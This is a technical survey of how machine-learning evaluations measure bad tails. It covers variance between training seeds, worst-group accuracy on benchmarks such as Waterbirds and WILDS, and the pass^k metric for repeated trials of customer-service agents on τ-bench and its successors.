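Ignoring outlier seeds does no harm if they are only measurement noise. Picard believed that some seeds were intrinsically better, because the spread between his runs did not shrink with further training. Jordan (2023) tested this in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* by training the same CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times. The runs averaged 94.42% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst.

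Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images each and found that networks that did well on one half did hardly better than average on the other. The best quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the single best network was no better than average.

Jordan then estimated how much of the spread reflected real differences between networks. Each test image has its own error rate, the share of networks that misclassify it. If each network misclassified images independently at those rates, accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.145 points, compared with 0.149 in the actual runs. From this small excess, he estimated that accuracy on unlimited new images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. Real differences therefore account for only about a twentieth of the measured variance, so a run half a point below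 average on the test set should be only about 0.025 points below average on new images.

Jordan also derived how large the noise should be when there are only two classes. The result depends on the networks being calibrated as a group, meaning that if 35% of them label certain images as cats, about 35% of those images should be cats. When this holds and the real differences between networks are small, the variance in test accuracy is approximately the error rate divided by twice the number of test images. A 5% error rate on 10,000 images gives a standard deviation of 0.16 points. Picard's longer runs had a 9.3% error rate, for which the formula gives 0.22 points, and he measured 0.20. His task had ten classes, so this is only a rough check, but noise from the test set could plausibly explain nearly all of the spread he found.

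Jordan found real differences between seeds in some other cases. After very short training, with only four passes through the data, the standard deviation on new images was 0.52 points, close to the measured 0.56. Seeds also mattered for BERT-Large, a language model that sometimes fails when developers fine-tune it (train it further for a particular task). Over 1,000 fine-tuning runs, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.24 points on the test set and an estimated 2.08 on new data. For the smaller BERT-Base, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21.

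Seeds also mattered more when the test images differed from the training images. Models trained on ImageNet photographs had a real standard deviation of 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, had already found much larger differences of this kind. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. On standard ImageNet photographs, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Independent errors on the 50,000 test images would produce a spread of less than 0.2 points, so the larger spread on pixelated images reflected real differences between models. If the scores were normally distributed, the worst of the 50 would classify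 about 14% of the pixelated images correctly and the best about 25%.

D'Amour and colleagues attribute the differences between seeds to training data that leave many aspects of a model's behaviour undetermined. Several sets of weights can do equally well on ordinary photographs while relying on different image features, and the seed determines which set training finds. In their experiments, accuracy on ordinary images correlated only weakly with accuracy on corrupted ones, so choosing the seed with the best standard score would give little protection against poor accuracy on corrupted images.

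Ten models for detecting an eye disease from photographs of the retina, again differing only in their seeds, also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample did not explain the difference (p = 0.007).

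For a model that has finished training and is tested on data similar to its training data, a worst-seed score mostly measures luck with the test set. The score is more informative when training is unstable or the test data differ from the training data.

Reinforcement learning often falls into the unstable category. In Agarwal and colleagues' Atari data, each run's score was already an average over 100 rollouts, but on some games the 100 runs still formed separate clusters, which evaluation noise is unlikely to produce. In simulated tasks, researchers can check for such noise by evaluating the apparently worst policy again on new rollouts. If its score stays low, the policy really is worse.

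Even when a run is truly bad, its seed may not be the cause. Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice with the same 100 seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores, because computations on graphics processors are not fully repeatable. Someone who reuses the "worst seed" may therefore get an ordinary result.

### Who is exposed to a bad run?

A developer can train several models with different seeds and keep only the best. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that developers should tune the seed like any other setting. In a review of 85 papers on language processing, he found that more than half used seeds in ways he considered risky, such as fixing a single seed to make results replicable. Jordan's results suggest that tuning the seed can find a better model with BERT-Large, but with BERT-Base it would mostly select a model that happened to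 score well on the validation data.

If the developer can identify and discard bad runs, users never encounter them, so a worst-seed score mainly indicates how much training will cost. Bad runs matter more to people who can train only once and to those whose systems continue to learn while in use. Chan and colleagues were thinking partly of the second group when they warned that unpredictable performance during learning could be costly or dangerous.

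Users are still exposed to variation between rollouts, since even a good policy can produce some with low returns. Some researchers therefore train policies to maximise the CVaR of the return directly. Rigter (2022) showed in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that several policies can share the best possible CVaR but have different average returns, and developed a method that chooses the one with the highest average. A developer who optimises only for CVaR could otherwise give up average performance without improving the tail.

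Experiments also usually produce much more data on rollouts than on training runs. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, used several of Chan and colleagues' metrics to study agents that defend simulated computer networks. They trained each configuration 25 times and evaluated the final policies over 1,000 episodes, with CVaR at the 5% level. A 5% tail contains 50 of the 1,000 episodes but only about one of the 25 training runs. The whole project took around 1,478 processor days, including preliminary experiments, so adding enough training runs to measure a 5% tail across seeds would have required a lot more computing time.

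Bates and colleagues compared different ways of rewarding the agents. One penalized the agent only when the attacker had taken over every computer in the network. Training with this reward was far steadier over time than with more detailed rewards, but on average the resulting agents protected the network worse than those trained with any other reward.

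## Worst-group accuracy as a benchmark score, 2019 to 2026

Some failures occur with every seed because the system has learned a rule from its training data that doesn't work for certain inputs. Ducks in photographs usually have water behind them, so an image classifier can recognise most ducks by detecting water, but it will then misclassify a duck standing in a field. Researchers call this pattern a spurious correlation because it holds for most of the training data but isn't part of the task. Few photographs show ducks in fields, so these errors barely lower the average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy reveals the problem only if someone has defined "ducks in fields" as a group.

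Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, and the model has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

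They also defined groups in two existing datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to identify blond hair. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. In MultiNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Words such as "never" are common in contradictions, so the smallest group is pairs in which the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first.

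Standard training minimises the loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is, averaged over all training examples. It produced an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% on Waterbirds, 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA, and 82.5% and 65.7% on MultiNLI.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. If L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g of a model with parameters θ, the aim is to find

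minimum over θ of { maximum over g of L_g(θ) }.

The model doesn't need to know an example's group when it makes a prediction, but the training algorithm does. Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight, with all the weights adding up to one, and repeat four steps:

1. Pick a group at random, draw a training example from it, and compute the loss.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small constant.
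3. Rescale all the weights so that they again add up to one.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose all four Waterbirds groups have a weight of 0.25, η is 0.1, and the algorithm draws a waterbird on land with a loss of 2. The algorithm multiplies that group's weight by exp(0.2), or 1.22. After rescaling, the group's weight is 0.29 and the others fall to 0.24. Over many steps, groups with high losses gain weight, so the model adjusts more to their examples. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest average loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

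At first, group DRO achieved little on two of the three datasets. The networks were large enough to fit almost every training example, so the training loss was close to zero in every group and group DRO had no worst group to improve. The networks had in effect memorised the rare examples without learning anything that helped with new ones. Group DRO worked much better once Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorisation, either with a strong penalty on large network weights or by stopping training early. Each pair of figures in the table gives worst-group test accuracy, first after standard training and then after group DRO.

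| Dataset | Usual settings | Strong weight penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 → 76.9 | 21.3 → 84.6 | 6.7 → 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 → 41.1 | 37.8 → 86.7 | 25.0 → 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 → 66.4 | no benefit | 66.0 → 77.7 |

The same restrictions made standard training worse for rare groups in the two image datasets. When only the average counts, a network that can't fit every image loses the least by doing badly on a very small group, such as one with 56 images. Group DRO with early stopping lowered average accuracy by one to three points. Memorisation doesn't explain the 17-point gain on Waterbirds under the usual settings, since both networks had fitted all the training images there too.

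Small groups also had a larger gap between training and test accuracy. In one Waterbirds model, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This gave small groups more weight in training. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

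They also tested a much simpler method, which trains as usual but samples equally from every group. After tuning, it reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, below standard training, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

### WILDS and its rules

Worst-group accuracy became a leaderboard score with *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets. The researchers wanted changes between training and test data that occur in practice, such as new hospitals or later years, instead of artificial ones such as pasted backgrounds. Four datasets use a tail metric, and the other six use various averages, such as accuracy at a new hospital.

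| Dataset and task | Score | Standard training | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments: detect toxic comments | Lowest accuracy among 16 groups | 56.0% | 92.2% average over all comments |
| FMoW: identify land use in satellite images | Accuracy in the worst of five regions | 32.3% | 48.6% when training includes recent images |
| PovertyMap: estimate wealth from satellite images | Lower of the urban and rural correlations with survey data | 0.45 | 0.60 when training includes the test countries |
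| Amazon: predict star ratings from reviews | 10th percentile of accuracy across users | 53.8% | 71.9% average over all reviews |

The comparisons for FMoW and PovertyMap are more informative because they show what the same kind of model can achieve on the same test data. For the other two, the gap between the average and the tail includes some noise and some real differences in difficulty. If a model's true accuracy were 71.9% for every Amazon user, and each user had 100 test reviews, the 10th percentile of measured accuracy would still be about 66% by chance.

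FMoW also shows that the worst group can change over time. Its training images date from before 2013 and its test images from 2016 onwards. On held-out images from the earlier period, accuracy was lowest in Europe, at 58.4%, while Africa's 69.1% was one of the two highest among the five regions. On the later images, accuracy in Africa fell to 32.3%, while every other region stayed above 55%. A developer who identified the worst region using images from the training period would have tried to improve results for Europe.

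Koh and colleagues fixed the training, validation and test splits and supplied the scoring code. They asked developers to choose models and settings using only the validation set, and to save the test set for the final evaluation. The validation data usually differ from the training data in the same way the test data do; for example, they may come from a third set of cameras. The main leaderboard is for training methods that use the default network and no outside data, and a separate leaderboard takes all other submissions. For their own baselines, Koh and colleagues ran at least three replicates, and five seeds on CivilComments, and reported the mean and standard deviation. The mean is suitable for comparing methods but gives little information about the worst run.

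Most of the specialised methods they tried did not help. Group DRO raised the CivilComments score from 56.0% to 70.0%, but it scored slightly below standard training on FMoW (30.8%), Amazon (53.3%) and PovertyMap (0.39). Two other methods, CORAL and IRM, penalise a network for representing data from different sources differently. Of these four scores, they also improved only the one on CivilComments, to about 66%. Koh and colleagues attribute that gain to their implementation, which sampled equally from each group. When they tuned the strength of the penalties, they ended up with the lowest value they had tried.

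### Tuned baselines and simple balancing

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) had found a similar result in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which tested image classifiers on types of image absent from their training data, such as sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons. They used their test suite, DomainBed, to compare nine methods on seven datasets. For each method and each held-out type of image, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. Standard training with careful tuning did as well as any method.

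Its average also beat the best previously published result on each of four well-known datasets, for example 85.7% compared with 84.5% on PACS. Part of this advantage came from using a larger network than most earlier papers had used on PACS and VLCS.

DomainBed reports averages over the held-out types of image, and a tail metric would have given a less clear result. On lowest accuracy, standard training wins on two of the four datasets and loses on the other two. On VLCS, it had a higher average than the earlier method (77.4% against 75.9%) but a lower lowest accuracy (63.3% against 67.6%).

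Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) showed in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that balancing the data matches the best specialised methods on worst-group benchmarks. They either gave more weight to examples from small classes and groups or discarded examples until the sizes were equal. Both approaches train faster than the specialised methods and add no settings to tune.

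Discarding images until the four Waterbirds groups are equal in size leaves 56 in each, or 224 of the original 4,795. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a theoretical explanation of why discarding data can help, for linear classifiers that place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. The position of such a boundary depends on extreme examples, and a large group contains more of them than a small one. When extreme values are common, the large groups therefore shift the boundary towards a rule that relies on the spurious feature, and equalising the group sizes removes this effect. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, although they often end in a linear classifier.

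### Group labels in the validation data

Idrissi and colleagues also found that group labels matter much more for choosing between models than for training them. A method that trains without group labels may still depend on them if its developers use worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method without a rule for choosing models is incomplete. They tested three rules. The first picks the model with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training sources. The second leaves out one training source at a time and tests on it. The third uses validation data from the test source. They call this third rule an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to compare methods. They limited the oracle to 20 queries per method, one for each combination of settings.

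The choice of rule can change the results a lot. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) found that models with high validation accuracy on the training sources often did poorly on the test source. It attributes this to the validation data containing the same spurious correlation as the training data, so choosing models by that accuracy favours those that rely on the correlation. Some methods may therefore have scored lower in DomainBed than they could have. Koh and colleagues found that validation data from new sources worked as well or better for choosing models in WILDS, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found the opposite in DomainBed. WILDS generally has many more sources, which may explain the difference.

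Waterbirds lets developers estimate worst-group accuracy with unusual precision, because Sagawa and colleagues skewed only the training set. In the validation and test sets, half of the waterbirds are on land. From the proportions they give, the validation set should have about 140 waterbirds on land, compared with about 14 if they had split it from the skewed training data. At an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 2.5 points with 140 images and 8 points with 14. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that with a real dataset, the validation set would usually be skewed like the training set.

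### Published gaps and sampling error

The test groups in WILDS are larger, but still too small to measure the differences between leading methods precisely. CivilComments has 16 groups, for toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities. The smallest, toxic comments that mention "other religions", has 520 test comments. Models trained with group DRO classified 72.0% of these correctly. The standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28/520), or 2.0 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 68% to 76%.

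Group DRO's 14-point lead over standard training is far too large to be sampling error, but its lead over simple reweighting by class, which scored 69.2%, is only 0.8 points. These last two methods classify the same comments, so some of the noise cancels out in the difference. If they disagree on 10% of the comments, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.10/520), or 1.4 points. At that rate, a group would need over 6,000 comments for a 0.8-point lead to exceed two standard errors. Training with more seeds wouldn't reduce this error, because every run is tested on the same 520 comments.

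The original comparison between group DRO and equal sampling is also imprecise on CelebA. The reported standard errors are 2.3 and 2.8 points, which implies that the test set has only about 180 blond men. If the two results are treated as independent, group DRO's lead of 5.6 points is about 1.5 standard errors of the difference. Its lead is about two standard errors on Waterbirds and about six on MultiNLI.

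Small groups also make it harder to choose a model. The CivilComments validation set is about a third the size of the test set, so its smallest group should have around 175 comments, and accuracy on that group should have a standard error of about 3.5 points. IRM and class reweighting both had a worst-group accuracy of 65.9% on the validation set, but on the test set IRM scored 66.3% and class reweighting scored 69.2%.

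To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues made the test set three times as large as in the original dataset and merged rarer identities into broader ones, such as "other religions" and "LGBTQ". They also dropped comments about psychiatric or mental illness as a scored group, because there were too few to measure accuracy well. Baseline accuracy on these comments seemed higher than on the other groups, so dropping the group probably did not affect the worst-group score.

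Most of the variation between groups in the group DRO models' accuracy on toxic comments appears to be real rather than sampling noise. Accuracy ranged from 69.2% for comments that mention Christians to 79.6% for those that mention Black people, and the measured variance across the eight identities is 12.3 (a standard deviation of 3.5 points). Lum, Zhang and Bower's correction subtracts the sampling variance, about 1.5, which leaves 10.8, or a standard deviation of 3.3 points. This is approximate because some comments mention several identities.

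It is less clear which group is worst. Comments that mention Christians scored 2.8 points below those that mention other religions, with a standard error of about 2.4 points. A worst-group score can therefore be good evidence that a model treats groups unequally without reliably showing which group needs attention. The score is also somewhat too low because it is the minimum of 16 noisy estimates.

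### Benchmarks that disagree about the best method

In 2023, Yang and colleagues released SubpopBench, which compares 22 methods on a common set of datasets. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, used SubpopBench's published results to check whether different datasets favour the same methods. Across methods, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only mildly correlated with worst-group accuracy on CelebA, and negatively correlated with that on NICO++, a set of images of objects in different contexts. DFR, which retrains only the last layer of a network on balanced data, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

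Bell and colleagues rule out a ceiling effect on one of the datasets because the scores had a similar spread on both, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points. But noise can also produce a spread. They report NICO++ scores of 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78% for three methods, which equal 15, 16 and 17 out of 45. This suggests that each score rests on a few dozen predictions, perhaps from several runs on an even smaller group. With 45 independent predictions, the standard error would be about 7 points. Much of the NICO++ ranking may therefore be due to chance, in which case it would differ from the ranking on any other benchmark.

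Even on a single dataset, the results depended on who ran the comparison. When Bell and colleagues followed the SubpopBench procedure, LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, replaced DFR as the best method on Waterbirds. LISA scored 87.0%, reweighting 86.7%, resampling 85.6% and group DRO 84.8%. Group DRO had scored 91.4% in Sagawa and colleagues' original experiments. That 6.6-point drop is three times the gap between LISA and group DRO in the later comparison, and it is too large to be sampling error. Differences in tuning are a likely cause, since Sagawa and colleagues had tuned the strength of the weight penalty and the adjustment for small groups.

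Bell and colleagues propose three tests for a benchmark of this kind. Standard training should produce unequal accuracy across groups. Different methods should get different worst-group scores. And the benchmark should agree most closely with others that pose a similar problem. To compare problems, they define

K = log( P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | standard model) ),

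computed on the worst test group. The reweighted model gives small groups more weight in training, which discourages it from using the spurious feature. A high K means that doing so helps the worst group a lot, so the spurious correlation must be a large part of the difficulty. K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++. If these values are right, NICO++ is difficult for other reasons, and there is no reason to expect methods for removing spurious correlations to rank the same way on it.

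ImageNetBG, a dataset of objects on varied backgrounds, failed all three tests. The standard deviation of accuracy across its groups was only 0.65 points after standard training, so it has no real worst group. MultiNLI passed the first two tests but failed the third, although it was the only dataset on which group DRO had clearly beaten equal sampling. That failure is weak evidence against MultiNLI because K depends on the type of model. Bell and colleagues note that values from image networks and language models are not comparable, which leaves CivilComments as the only suitable comparison. Waterbirds tied for the highest score on the third test with Citybirds, a near-copy that Bell and colleagues had made with urban and rural backgrounds. Including the copy may have raised Waterbirds' score.

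They advise either discarding invalid benchmarks before averaging or using the method that does best on the benchmark whose K is closest to that of one's own data. Averaging over all benchmarks favours group DRO, while averaging over only the valid ones favours resampling. Resampling beat group DRO on six of nine datasets, but by less than 0.2 points on two of them. If the two methods were equally likely to win on each dataset, resampling would still win on at least six about 25% of the time. Choosing by the closest K gave the best result on five of eight datasets, counting a tie. On MetaShift, it gave 72.3%, compared with 80.0% for resampling.

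Four methods combined high scores with little variation across the benchmarks: group DRO, resampling, reweighting and CRT, which retrains the last layer on balanced data. The last three are forms of balancing, which agrees with what Idrissi and colleagues had found.

### Groups that nobody labelled

A worst-group score covers only defined groups, and training on those groups can move errors elsewhere. On CivilComments, Koh and colleagues found that, among non-toxic comments, group DRO models balanced by class did worst on those that mention Black people. They then trained new models that treated comments mentioning Black people as separate groups. Accuracy improved slightly on those comments but fell on others, including non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people. The drop could be measured because the benchmark has labels for both identities. However, it has too few comments that mention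 particular combinations of identities to measure accuracy on those, so a model could get worse on them without affecting the score.

Approximate groups may be good enough. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment without the gender label, using instead a label for wearing lipstick and four distractors, such as glasses and smiling. Combined with hair colour, these labels gave 64 groups. The resulting model scored 78.9% on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% using the correct labels and 37.8% with standard training. However, lipstick is closely related to gender in these photographs, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when developers have no idea which feature matters.

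Another option is to protect every group above a certain size, whether or not anyone has labelled it. The worst possible group that makes up a share p of the data consists of the examples with the highest losses, so its average loss is the CVaR at level p. A model with a low CVaR must therefore do reasonably well on any group of at least that size. Koh and colleagues mention this guarantee, but it is weak for small groups. If a model is right on 97.3% of examples, the worst possible 5% of the data contains all its errors, and the model is wrong on 54% of that group. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, and a group that small gets no protection because the model could be wrong on every example in it. Sagawa and colleagues also warn that training against every possible group can make a model too pessimistic, since many of those groups would never occur in practice.

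Other researchers have tried to find the groups automatically, for example by clustering the data or looking for examples with high losses. This reduces the need for group labels in training, but developers still need them in the validation data to choose a model by worst-group accuracy.

A better training method may not raise a low worst-group score if the data for that group are noisy. Koh and colleagues considered including in WILDS a dataset of pedestrians whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Models did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, even though these groups made up more than 90% of the stops and so had plenty of training data. Training separate models for them did not reduce the disparity. Koh and colleagues suggest that the data were noisier for these groups, possibly because of biased policing, and they left the dataset out.

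### Scores since 2022

The WILDS website still describes the project as under active development, and its software still computes the leaderboard metrics. But the latest update on the home page is version 2.0, which papers were already using in 2022. That version added unlabelled data to eight of the datasets without changing the labelled data or the metrics, so old and new scores remain comparable.

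Progress on the worst-region score for FMoW has been uneven. Wizwand's *Satellite Image Classification on FMoW WILDS*, a list of published results, ranks DFR first at 42.8%, from a December 2024 paper. The next method has 35.5%, and standard training and group DRO are both at about 31%, almost the same as in 2020. DFR's score is about 10 points above the original baseline and 6 points below what standard training had achieved with recent images in the training data. The list has no later results, but such lists can easily miss papers, so this is only weak evidence that people have stopped competing.

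In Bell and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the best worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 72.5%, from group DRO, compared with 70.0% in the original WILDS paper. They used a larger language model, so there is little sign of progress in the training methods. Researchers have continued to build worst-group benchmarks, including Stylized Meta-Album in 2025.

Foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to a task, have raised scores more than specialised training methods on at least one WILDS dataset. In iWildCam, a model identifies animals in photographs from new camera locations. The metric, macro F1, gives each species equal weight but isn't a worst-group score. Standard training scored 31.0 in the original paper, and the best specialised method scored 32.8. According to Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, standard training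 of a large pretrained vision model reached 41.4 in 2022, about ten points more than standard training in the original paper, and a different way of fine-tuning such a model reached 46.

These models would belong on the separate WILDS leaderboard because they use outside data. The iWildCam results also predate current foundation models by several years. Macro F1 can rise when many species improve, even if the worst one does not. This matters because the worst group can be far behind the others, as on FMoW, where a model can score above 55% in four regions and 32% in the fifth.

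## Pass^k and repeated agent trials, 2024 to 2026

Pass^k requires only repeated trials of the same task, not the predefined groups that worst-group accuracy requires. Yao and colleagues proposed the metric for jobs such as customer service, where thousands of people may make the same request in different words and should all get the same result.

### A τ-bench task from start to finish

τ-bench has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. In one of the shop tasks, GPT-4 plays a customer called Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions available. Her instructions tell her to mention both requests together. If the shop will only do one, she prefers the one that saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and not very talkative.

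The agent can't see these instructions. It gets a written policy and 15 tools, seven of which change the shop's records. The others look up customers, orders and products, do arithmetic, or pass the customer to a human. To succeed, the agent has to do roughly the following:

1. Ask for Mei's name and postcode and use them to find her account.
2. Look up her order and the prices of the alternative beds and chairs.
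3. Notice that the policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei can't have both.
4. Tell her that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64.
5. Get her confirmation and submit the return.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the only correct final state, which records the water bottle's return and no other changes. It also searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. The agent can otherwise word its messages and order its searches in any way. The check misses some policy violations. For example, an agent that submitted the return without asking Mei to confirm would still pass.

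The tools enforce some of the policy's rules, and the agent has to follow the rest. Following the policy mattered more at the airline, which has complicated rules on baggage and cancellations. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy, GPT-4o's average success rate fell by 22 points at the airline but only four in the shop, where common sense was usually enough.

A task with two acceptable outcomes would make a reliable agent look unreliable, since the customer might choose differently each time. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote the instructions until they could find no ambiguity. They also ran every shop task at least 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked those with low success rates.

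The customer still words things differently in each trial. Yao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a language model's word choices are, to 0 for the agent and 1 for the customer. Most of the variation between trials therefore probably started with the customer, and pass^k measured how well the agent handled it.

### Counting sets of trials without a failure

Suppose an evaluator runs each task n times, and the agent succeeds c times on a particular task. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as

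pass^k = mean over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k trials that contain no failure. With five trials, for example, there are ten ways to choose three. If the agent failed once, four of those ten sets leave out the failure, so the task contributes 0.4 to pass^3. The table shows the calculation for a benchmark with only three tasks.

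| Successes in five trials | pass^1 | pass^3 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over the three tasks | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

If the agent's true success rate on a task is p, any set of k independent trials has a p^k chance of containing only successes. The share of sets that contain only successes is therefore p^k on average, so the estimate is unbiased. A simpler formula, (c/n)^k, would give 0.51 instead of 0.4 for the second task, and it is too high on average. When k equals n, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks that the agent solved in every trial.

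Yao and colleagues tested twelve models and compared them mainly on pass^1, which ranged from 15% to 61% in the shop, with GPT-4o scoring highest. GPT-4o's pass^8 was about 25%, which is the chance that it would satisfy eight customers who all made the same request. If each customer's request were instead picked at random from the 115 tasks, the chance of satisfying all eight would be about 2% (0.61^8).

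### Why agents with the same average diverge

Since pass^k is the average of p^k over tasks, its shape depends on how the success rates differ between tasks. The average of the squares of a set of numbers equals the square of their average plus their variance, so

pass^2 = (pass^1)² + variance of p across tasks.

Two agents with the same pass^1 can therefore differ on pass^2 only if one agent's success rates vary more across tasks. This variance is largest for an agent like B from the first section, whose rates are all 0 or 1, and zero for one like A, whose rates are all the same.

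Even a task that the agent solves 99% of the time contributes only 0.82 to pass^20. As k grows, the curve levels off at the share of tasks the agent never fails. A flat curve doesn't by itself show that an agent performs well, because an agent that never solves any task also has one.

### Values of k beyond the number of trials

An evaluator who has run each task eight times can estimate pass^k for k up to eight. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, show that testing more tasks generally does not extend this range. They treat the tasks as random draws from a large population, each with its own success rate p. With n trials per task, an evaluator can estimate the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n, but usually not of higher powers. They wrote about pass@k, but the same argument applies to pass^k with successes and failures swapped.

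For example, suppose agent C never solves a quarter of the tasks and has a two-in-three chance of solving each of the others on any trial. Agent D always solves a quarter of the tasks and has a one-in-three chance on each of the others. With two trials per task, both agents should succeed twice on about a third of the tasks, once on another third and never on the rest, so adding more tasks would not distinguish them. Yet pass^8 is 0.03 for C and 0.25 for D. A third trial per task would start to distinguish them, since pass^3 is 0.22 for C and 0.28 for D.

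Two trials per task are sometimes enough to determine pass^k for larger k. If an agent's two trials agreed on every one of a very large number of tasks, its success rates would all have to be 0 or 1, so pass^k would be the same for every k. In other cases, an evaluator has to assume something about how success rates are distributed across tasks to estimate pass^k for larger k.

Singh and Singh measured how much such assumptions matter for pass@k, using published data with 10,000 attempts at each problem. They tested how precisely 16 attempts per problem could determine the share of problems that would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Even with sampling noise removed, the highest share consistent with the data was 1.5 to 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and problem set. With 64 attempts, the highest and lowest shares differed by less than 4% in all four cases. A popular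 statistical model, the beta-binomial, overestimated the unsolved share by 6% to 43% in three cases and underestimated it by a factor of more than 85 in the fourth.

They also derived a simple range that doesn't require such a model. Converted to pass^k, it places pass^k between (pass^n)^(k/n) and pass^n for any k above n. If pass^4 is 0.5, pass^8 is between 0.25 and 0.5, before allowing for sampling error. The range widens as k grows, so a company with millions of customers can't learn from four or eight trials how often an agent would fail on a common request.

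### A phone company and a bank

Two later benchmarks from Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, made the tasks harder and kept pass^k. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company whose customers have their own tools. The agent can switch on roaming in the company's records, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode, so the agent has to explain what to do. A program combined simple faults into 2,285 possible tasks, and Barres and colleagues chose 114 of them. They ran each task four times.

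GPT-4.1 had a pass^1 of 74% in the shop, 56% at the airline and 34% at the phone company. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a pass^1 of 49% at the phone company and about the same at the airline, but its pass^k fell faster at the phone company. By the formula above, its success rates must have varied less from task to task there, with more tasks that it solved only some of the time. Much of the difficulty came from having to guide the customer. When the agent could operate the phone itself, pass^1 was 18 points higher for GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for OpenAI's o4-mini.

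Barres and colleagues also checked how often the simulated customer made a mistake that prevented the agent from completing the task. This happened in 6 of 50 shop, 13 of 100 airline and 3 of 50 phone company conversations. Such mistakes limit pass^k more than pass^1. If they occurred at random in 12% of shop conversations, a perfect agent would score 0.88 on pass^1, 0.60 on pass^4 and 0.36 on pass^8. The real limit on pass^k may well be higher, because the mistakes could come mostly from a few confusing tasks. The 12% figure is also uncertain, because it is based on only six conversations with mistakes.

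*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) moved the setting to a bank with 698 internal documents. The agent must search them to find the rules, and some of its tools appear only in the documents. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to settle the dispute first. Many agents instead handled the requests in the order the customer made them.

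The best pass^1 on the 97 bank tasks was 25.5%, from GPT-5.2 searching the documents with shell commands. The best pass^4 was 13.4%, or 13 tasks, from the same model with a different search tool. Its pass^1 with that tool was 24.7%, only three fewer successes out of 388 trials. Using Singh and Singh's range, a pass^4 of 13.4% would be compatible with a pass^8 from 1.8% to 13.4%.

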